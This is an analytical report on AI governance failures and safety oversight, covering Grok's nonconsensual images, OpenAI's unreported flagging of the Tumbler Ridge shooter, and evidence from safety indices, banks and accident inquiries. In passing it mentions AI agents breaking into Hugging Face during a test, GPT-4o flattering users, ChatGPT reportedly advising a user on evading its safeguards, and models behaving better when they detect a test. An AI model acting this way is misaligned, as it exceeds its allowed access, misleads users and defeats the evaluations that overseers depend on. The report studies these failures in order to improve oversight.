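Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment for Grok before adding it to the platform.

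Neither regulator had reached a decision by early December. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October. Ofcom had found that some accounts could access pornography without proof of age, but this fault was unrelated to the Grok reports and X had corrected it. Narrowing the case may speed it up, but it had already been open for nearly eleven months, which is slow given that X can change the product in a day.

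British law also covers only part of the problem. Ofcom is investigating X, which spread the images, but not xAI, which built the image generator. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography.

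The EU has since banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable, effective safeguards. The ban could therefore cover a general chatbot with an image tool as poorly protected as Grok's, even if its developer never intended this use.

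Enforcement will be difficult. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that most of the largest "nudifier" sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Europe has no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas new American and British rules give platforms 48 hours. Removal helps, but other people may have copied the image by then, so it matters more how well the tool itself limits what users can generate.

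### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI's abuse detection had flagged her ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities" in June 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

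The Wall Street Journal found that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days. According to Israel National News's account of the Journal's report, employees debated whether her messages pointed to a real threat, and some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it. The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which is critical of the company, says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the review team formally recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused, though no court has tested that claim.

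OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack. Its policy, as quoted by Edelson, required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's reviewers seem to have looked mainly for a plan, but a person can be an imminent risk without describing one to a chatbot.

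O'Leary said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun loosening them before the attack. In her letter, she didn't mention any review of accounts the company had already banned under the stricter test. Such a review might have brought this account back to someone's attention before the attack.

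OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the police had published her name. The ban enforced OpenAI's usage policy but did not end her access to ChatGPT or warn anyone near her.

OpenAI promised to improve this system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which its detectors raise an alert. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

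It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The province argues in its lawsuit that a single call to the police could have prevented it. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns. A further warning, this time from OpenAI, might have changed little, or it might have reached officers who had good reason to take it seriously.

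The courts may soon have better evidence. Witnesses, victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI in California. In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claims and keep the chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). This argument seems to fit claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. On 5 December, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that a judge had ordered the conversations made public.

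Those conversations could show whether the model failed in addition to the referral process. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards.

### The case against reporting more users

OpenAI has given two reasons for not reporting users to the police more readily. One is the privacy of the many people who use ChatGPT responsibly. The other, which it gave to the Globe and Mail, is that an unannounced police visit could cause a young person "distress".

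The privacy argument is stronger than it looks from the case of a single murderer, because real attackers are very rare. Suppose that 100,000 users a year write something violent enough for review, and ten of them are planning an attack. If reviewers identify nine of the ten and wrongly report only 1% of the others, they will report about 1,000 harmless people to the police along with the nine attackers. Some of the 1,000 will be novelists or teenagers showing off, and others will be ill or frightened and may react badly to an officer at the door. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help.

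However, OpenAI could see only her messages, while the police knew about the earlier visits and the guns. A company that waits until it can establish an imminent threat by itself may never get the evidence it needs. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for consulting a specialist police unit than for making an emergency call, with strict limits on what the police may keep and do. The drawback is that the police would then hold private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's revised criteria lower the threshold somewhat, but outsiders cannot judge whether the new balance is right without figures on how many users it reports and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

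### How the three failures differ

| | GPT-4o | Grok's images | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented it | Those who approved the update | xAI and X | OpenAI's leaders could have warned the police, who might have been able to act |
| First known warning | Testers, before launch | Public reports, after launch | OpenAI's automated detection, eight months before the attack |
| Who responded | OpenAI | X, under pressure from regulators | OpenAI, by banning the account; the police heard only after the attack |
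| Time taken | Four days from full release to full rollback | Ten days from Ofcom's first contact to X's stated limits | No referral in eight months |
| What changed | Behaviour problems can block a launch | X's limits on the Grok account, and later an EU ban | Looser referral criteria and a direct police contact |

With GPT-4o, the testers' warning reached the people who made the decision, but no rule required them to weigh it against the A/B results. Giving testers the right to demand a short delay might have been enough. The same right would have helped much less at xAI, where two or three people could hardly have tested a product with tens of millions of users. xAI needed more safety staff and a filter for Grok that worked on the first day.

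In June 2025, OpenAI's detection system flagged the user and some reviewers wanted to call the police, but management decided against it. Letting any one reviewer refer a user to the police would bring back the problem of false alarms. It would be better to let a reviewer who disagrees with management take the case to an outside expert on violence, who has no stake in the product and could make the referral.

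The harms also differ in how far a company can undo them. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but it couldn't take back bad advice people had already followed. Copies of an intimate image can circulate for years, and nothing reverses a shooting. A quick response is therefore a reasonable safeguard against an annoying personality, but most of the protection against the other two harms has to come before they happen.

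### Harms below the catastrophic threshold

The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell far below the thresholds for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. The European Code comes closer to covering everyday harm, because its reportable incidents include serious harm to fundamental rights, which might cover Grok's images. xAI had signed that part of the Code, but the Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026.

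The high threshold keeps OpenAI's attention on the gravest risks, but it also means that the company's most formal procedures cover events that are still hypothetical, while less formal ones handled the harms people suffered. The Preparedness Framework did not require the Safety Advisory Group to examine GPT-4o for sycophancy.

Everyday failures can also expose weaknesses that matter in a catastrophe. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. In June 2026, the company's on-call staff let a hacking test continue although the agents were exchanging unexpected messages. In both cases somebody noticed a problem, but the work went ahead because the evidence was unclear. If OpenAI had made pausing the normal response to such doubts after the first case, it would have been better prepared for the second.

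Because the thresholds are high, a reviewer assessing one violent user probably doesn't qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protection. Even for employees who do qualify, that protection wouldn't cover a report to the RCMP.

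## Evidence on whether safety structure changes outcomes

It is hard to establish that companies with better safety arrangements cause less harm overall, even though it is easy to name, after an incident, an arrangement that might have prevented it, such as a tester's right to demand a delay. Several groups have graded AI developers on their policies and promises, but nobody has shown that the grades predict harm. The best statistical evidence comes from banks, where two studies link powerful or independent risk officers to better results in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, though other research complicates that finding.

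### What three indices measure

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, decided how much weight to give each one, and assigned letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades. Anthropic did best with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That may be true of some indicators, such as protection against malicious fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

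Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades are less informative about decisions on models than the category's name suggests, because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. In a separate category, safety frameworks, the experts considered who can approve a release.

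Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written in their frameworks. A quarter of each score was for risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. The median governance score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic had a post close to an executive risk officer. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each point would have scored 75%.

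The group acknowledges that a framework can make a company look more or less careful than it is, because the score depends on how much the company writes and how well. The group also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came second on governance with 38%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, its properties and its use. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy, which may account for some of the fall. The index measures disclosure and has no separate score for internal governance, so a company could fully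 describe a badly run safety process and still score well.

Only the Future of Life Institute tries to grade harm directly. Its "Current Harms" grade draws on four sets of safety benchmarks, three indicators of safeguards and privacy, a company's record of serious incidents, and its military work. One of the institute's reviewers called this "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that benchmarks probably understate harm, since they don't capture problems such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

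Companies with better governance grades tend to have better harm grades. Converting the letters to the index's grade points gives a correlation of about 0.77 across the nine companies, where 1 would be a perfect match. But this is weak evidence that governance reduces harm, because many of the same experts may have graded both, and a good impression of a company in one area can influence its grade in another. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, which failed on governance but got a C- for harms, and Meta, which got a D+ for governance but only a D- for harms.

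The grades also change when the companies' arrangements have barely changed. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic an A- for governance, and the December 2025 edition gave it a B-, although Anthropic had not revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in between. New evidence or stricter experts could explain the drop, but a researcher would be wrong to treat it as a change in structure.

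A developer can score well on risk assessment and still run an unsafe test. The 2026 index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five weeks later, during an OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red teaming and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

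One indicator directly concerns structure: the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google had built trust and safety assessments into its model launch process. Inflection passed even though most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, which shows how little a reader can learn about an organisation from a document.

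| Company | Governance grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 49% | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 35% | 83% |
| Google | C- | 11% | 77% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 24% | 73% |
| Meta | D+ | 15% | 67% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 22% | 67% |
| xAI | F | 16% | Did not sign |

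Google's results differ most between studies. Researchers who read only frameworks gave Google low scores because its framework doesn't specify who decides. Wang and colleagues read a wider range of the company's published documents and found evidence of a review before launch. Neither group could observe whether Google's reviewers ever stop a launch.

The White House study also gave fourteen companies full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, though many of them made no models that produce either and so had nothing to label. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but some may have kept their security arrangements secret. The two researchers who did the scoring initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments, mostly because the commitments were vague.

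Promises about whistleblowing are easier to compare with conduct, because disputes with employees often become public. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Its experts thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the policies those companies had described, and doubted that employees could rely on those policies. Meta, for example, had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

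Companies can also improve their compliance by promising less, so a study of kept promises could give a better score to a company that had removed a protection. The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. GovAI reasonably defends Anthropic's change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow.

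### Why the AI data cannot show cause and effect

A convincing study would need many companies with different structures and a reliable measure of the harm each one caused. Only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and they differ in size, products, customers and leadership as well as in who reports to whom. None has caused the kind of catastrophe the frameworks are meant to prevent, so they do not differ in that outcome.

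Developers also reorganise too often for anyone to see the effects of a single structure. OpenAI's head of safety systems lost direct access to the chief executive in March 2026 and had left by the end of July. A model released that August would have been developed under several arrangements, and if it misbehaved, nobody could tell which arrangement had led to the problem.

Disclosure is also uneven. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own reports for the center's latest transparency index, while the researchers had to prepare reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. An outsider who finds no evidence of a safeguard can't tell whether the company lacks it or just hasn't mentioned it.

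Incident counts have a worse problem, because a company that searches harder finds more incidents. Suppose a careful developer has 50 serious incidents in a year and detects 90% of them, while a careless one has 100 and detects 20%. The careful developer records 45 incidents and the careless one 20, so the careful developer looks more than twice as dangerous. Anthropic's total of break-ins during testing rose from three to four only because it searched more widely.

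Even a perfect count would leave cause and effect unclear. Leaders who care about safety may appoint a strong risk officer and also make cautious decisions themselves, in which case the officer would get credit for the leaders' caution. Harm can also lead companies to change their structure, as when OpenAI wrote new rules for stopping tests after the Hugging Face break-in. Wang and colleagues face the same problem with companies' promises, since they can't tell whether the promises led companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

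The new laws will provide little comparison, because California's rules apply to nearly all the leading American developers at once. A company could learn more by planting known flaws in a set of safeguard reports, assigning the reports at random to reviewers inside and outside its research division, and counting how many flaws each group found and reported. This would test whether reviewers notice and raise problems, but not whether executives listen to them.

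### Risk officers in banks

There are many more banks than frontier developers, and the crisis of 2007–2008 tested them all at about the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

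Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk during it. Tail risk was measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days. To check whether the pattern was limited to one crisis, the researchers followed banks from 1995 to 2010. A higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects a few cautious banks, but a new chief executive could still have strengthened risk management and cut risky lending at the same time.

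Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines at American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no clear link to performance or a negative one. So a company can show these signs and still lack the reporting line associated with better performance in a crisis.

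This evidence from banks is the closest available on OpenAI's decision to put its head of safety under research executives, and it counts against that decision. But it is only a correlation, and the banks may have chosen their reporting lines for reasons that also made them safer.

Other studies give reasons for caution:

- **Risk culture may last longer than any structure.** Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly a decade later. Performance in 1998 was about as important a predictor as how much a bank had borrowed. The pattern did not depend on banks keeping the same chief executive, which suggests that something lasting in their culture or business model affected the outcome.
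- **Expertise can encourage risk.** Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.
- **A risk officer can make others less careful.** Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, followed more than 150 large American banks and found that those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the newer, riskier derivatives. They suggest that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else had the job, and that many risk officers saw derivatives as a way to raise profits.

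A difference in what the studies measured could reconcile these findings with the earlier two. Ellul and Yerramilli measured mainly how much power risk managers had, while Pernell and her colleagues studied the effect of creating the post. An officer with high pay, senior rank and access to the board might reduce risk, while one with only a title might make everyone else feel safer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Alternatively, banks that already planned to buy more derivatives may have hired risk officers to manage them.

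### The Columbia and BP inquiries

Accident inquiries can examine one organisation in far more detail than a statistical study can. Their weakness is that investigators already know the outcome and rarely look for similar organisations that had no accident.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. In its *Report, Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation and culture as well as the foam. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Safety staff attended the important meetings but stayed passive, and their funding came from the programme they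 were supposed to check.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them, so that the people who wanted to fly could no longer exempt themselves. NASA headquarters would fund this body, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had already created a separate safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office failed because it had no direct authority over the programme's safety staff.

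The shuttle flights after the Columbia accident can't show whether NASA's reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, and it flew 22 more after Columbia without losing another. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. Likewise, several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that a frontier AI developer's safety structure was good.

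The US Navy's submarine safety programme, which the board cited as a model, has a longer record. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in October 2003 that the navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when the programme began. It had since lost one, the Scorpion, which had not been certified under the programme. The drop is large, but the navy also improved its designs, materials and training in those years, so independent checking can't explain all of it.

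After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) found that BP wrongly took its declining rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. A refinery with few such injuries can still be at high risk of an explosion.

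AI developers could make the same mistake with everyday measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that does well on these could still sabotage its developer's research or escape from a test.

The Baker panel recommended that BP's leaders make clear who was accountable for process safety, and that an independent monitor report to the board for at least five years. Its survey of workers found a much healthier safety culture at the Cherry Point refinery, in Washington state, than at Texas City or at Toledo, in Ohio. BP owned all five refineries surveyed, so structure at the top can't fully explain the differences between them.

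In April 2010, while the monitor was still at work, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The monitor covered refineries, not offshore wells, so the blowout does not prove that the panel's advice was wrong. An independent check protects only the activities it covers, so a company can still have an accident elsewhere in its operations. In AI, a committee that reviews releases would not have covered a break-in during an internal test unless its duties included testing.

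### Spending on prevention and on response

Most research on whether money is better spent before or after harm occurs is about natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares disaster spending, later damage and presidential election results across American counties. It estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness, including measures that reduce damage, saved about $15 in future damage. Yet voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending and not for preparedness, which gives politicians a reason to underinvest in preparedness.

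Estimates of the benefit of disaster preparation vary a lot, and they use different methods and cover different spending. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019) estimated that each dollar of federal grants for work such as strengthening buildings produced $6 in benefits, which suggests that this preparation was worth more than it cost.

No comparable study of AI developers appears to exist, and few developers publish what they spend on testing, safeguards or incident teams. The disaster figures would also be a poor guide to how an AI company should divide its budget. Engineers know from long records how often a river floods and what a flood costs, but nobody knows how often an AI model will help someone make a weapon. The figures are also average returns on past projects, so they don't show whether the next dollar should go to a better filter or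 to a team that can withdraw the model quickly.

The finding about voters probably applies better to AI companies. A company gets little public credit for preventing an incident, but customers and regulators notice a fast and open response. Executives may therefore underinvest in prevention even when it costs less than responding. The problem would be smaller if someone who did not depend on the public's reaction, such as a risk officer reporting to the board, had a say in the budget.

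### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The closest match between banks and AI companies is the commercial pressure on reviewers. Risk managers in banks had to ask the traders who earned the money to earn less, and research and product teams in AI companies are in a similar position to the traders. Competition adds to the pressure in both industries. Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, said in July 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing, meaning that it had to keep lending to private equity firms. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they weigh their models' risk against that of competitors' models.

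In both settings, earlier events that ended without disaster also made the next one look less urgent. NASA's managers had seen foam strikes before, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging unexpected messages weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Reviewers who are not responsible for meeting the schedule have less reason to be reassured by such a history.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. A bank's risk officer can track bad loans, borrowing and daily losses. Those measures failed badly in 2007, but people agreed on what they were measuring. AI developers still disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, and Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research is hard to apply. A model may also detect a test and behave better during it, a problem that doesn't arise when assessing loans or foam.

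The technical authority proposed after the Columbia accident would be hard to copy for the same reason. NASA had detailed written requirements, so an independent body could take charge of them and refuse exceptions. OpenAI had no written standard for a model with Critical capability until it was already developing such a model. An independent authority at an AI company would have to write many of its own rules. It would need researchers who understood the newest models to do this, and most of them work in the division it would be checking.

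The bank studies measured losses to the banks' own shareholders, whom a risk officer is employed to protect, but when an AI model helps a criminal or breaks into another company, most of the damage falls on outsiders. A risk officer at an AI developer might protect the company well, for example by avoiding lawsuits, and do much less for the public. Having the officer report to the board would not fix this unless the directors also had a duty to consider outsiders, as OpenAI's directors do on safety decisions.

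Poor measurement strengthens the case for independent reviewers because decisions then depend on judgement, where a manager's interest in a launch can do the most damage. But it also makes those reviewers easier to overrule, because they can't cite an agreed measure. An independent AI reviewer would therefore need more formal power than a bank's risk officer to have the same effect, such as the right to delay a release until the chief executive or the board has answered an objection in writing.

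### The case against three lines of defence

There is little direct evidence on the full three-lines scheme. Large banks had widely adopted it by the 2010s, partly because their supervisors expected it, so researchers had few similar banks without it to compare them with. The studies of risk officers test only part of the second line.

The strongest official criticism came from the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose 2013 report *Changing Banking for Good* concluded that the scheme had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" at British banks. The lines had blurred in practice, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. Senior bankers could also avoid blame for failures because so many others had shared the decisions. The commission wanted regulators to hold named individuals responsible for specific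 parts of a bank, and Britain introduced such rules in 2016.

Psychologists have shown that sharing responsibility can make people less likely to act. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom, during which another participant seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought that only they could hear it, 85% sought help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening and 31% when they thought four others were. The groups were small, and the students were strangers with no assigned jobs, so the experiment can't predict how a trained incident team will act. But it suggests that adding reviewers without saying who must act could make a company slower to respond.

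Something similar happened in the AI incidents. Different groups at OpenAI, each with some responsibility for safety, noticed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests continued.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that these are failures to apply it properly. The scheme makes the people running an activity, its first line, responsible for the risk, so they have no excuse for leaving safety to others. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which promotes the scheme, revised it in 2020 and put more emphasis on cooperation between the lines. Removing the second line would also leave research executives to judge models they want to release.

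That reply is less convincing because organisations so often make the same mistakes in applying the scheme. When the people being checked control reviewers' pay, promotion and access, one would expect blurred duties and weak reviewers. An AI company that adopts three lines could reduce the danger by giving one named person the duty to stop an unsafe test, and by letting reviewers go to the board without that person's permission. It would still need to check whether those powers work, for example by tracking how often staff use them and what happens to those who do.
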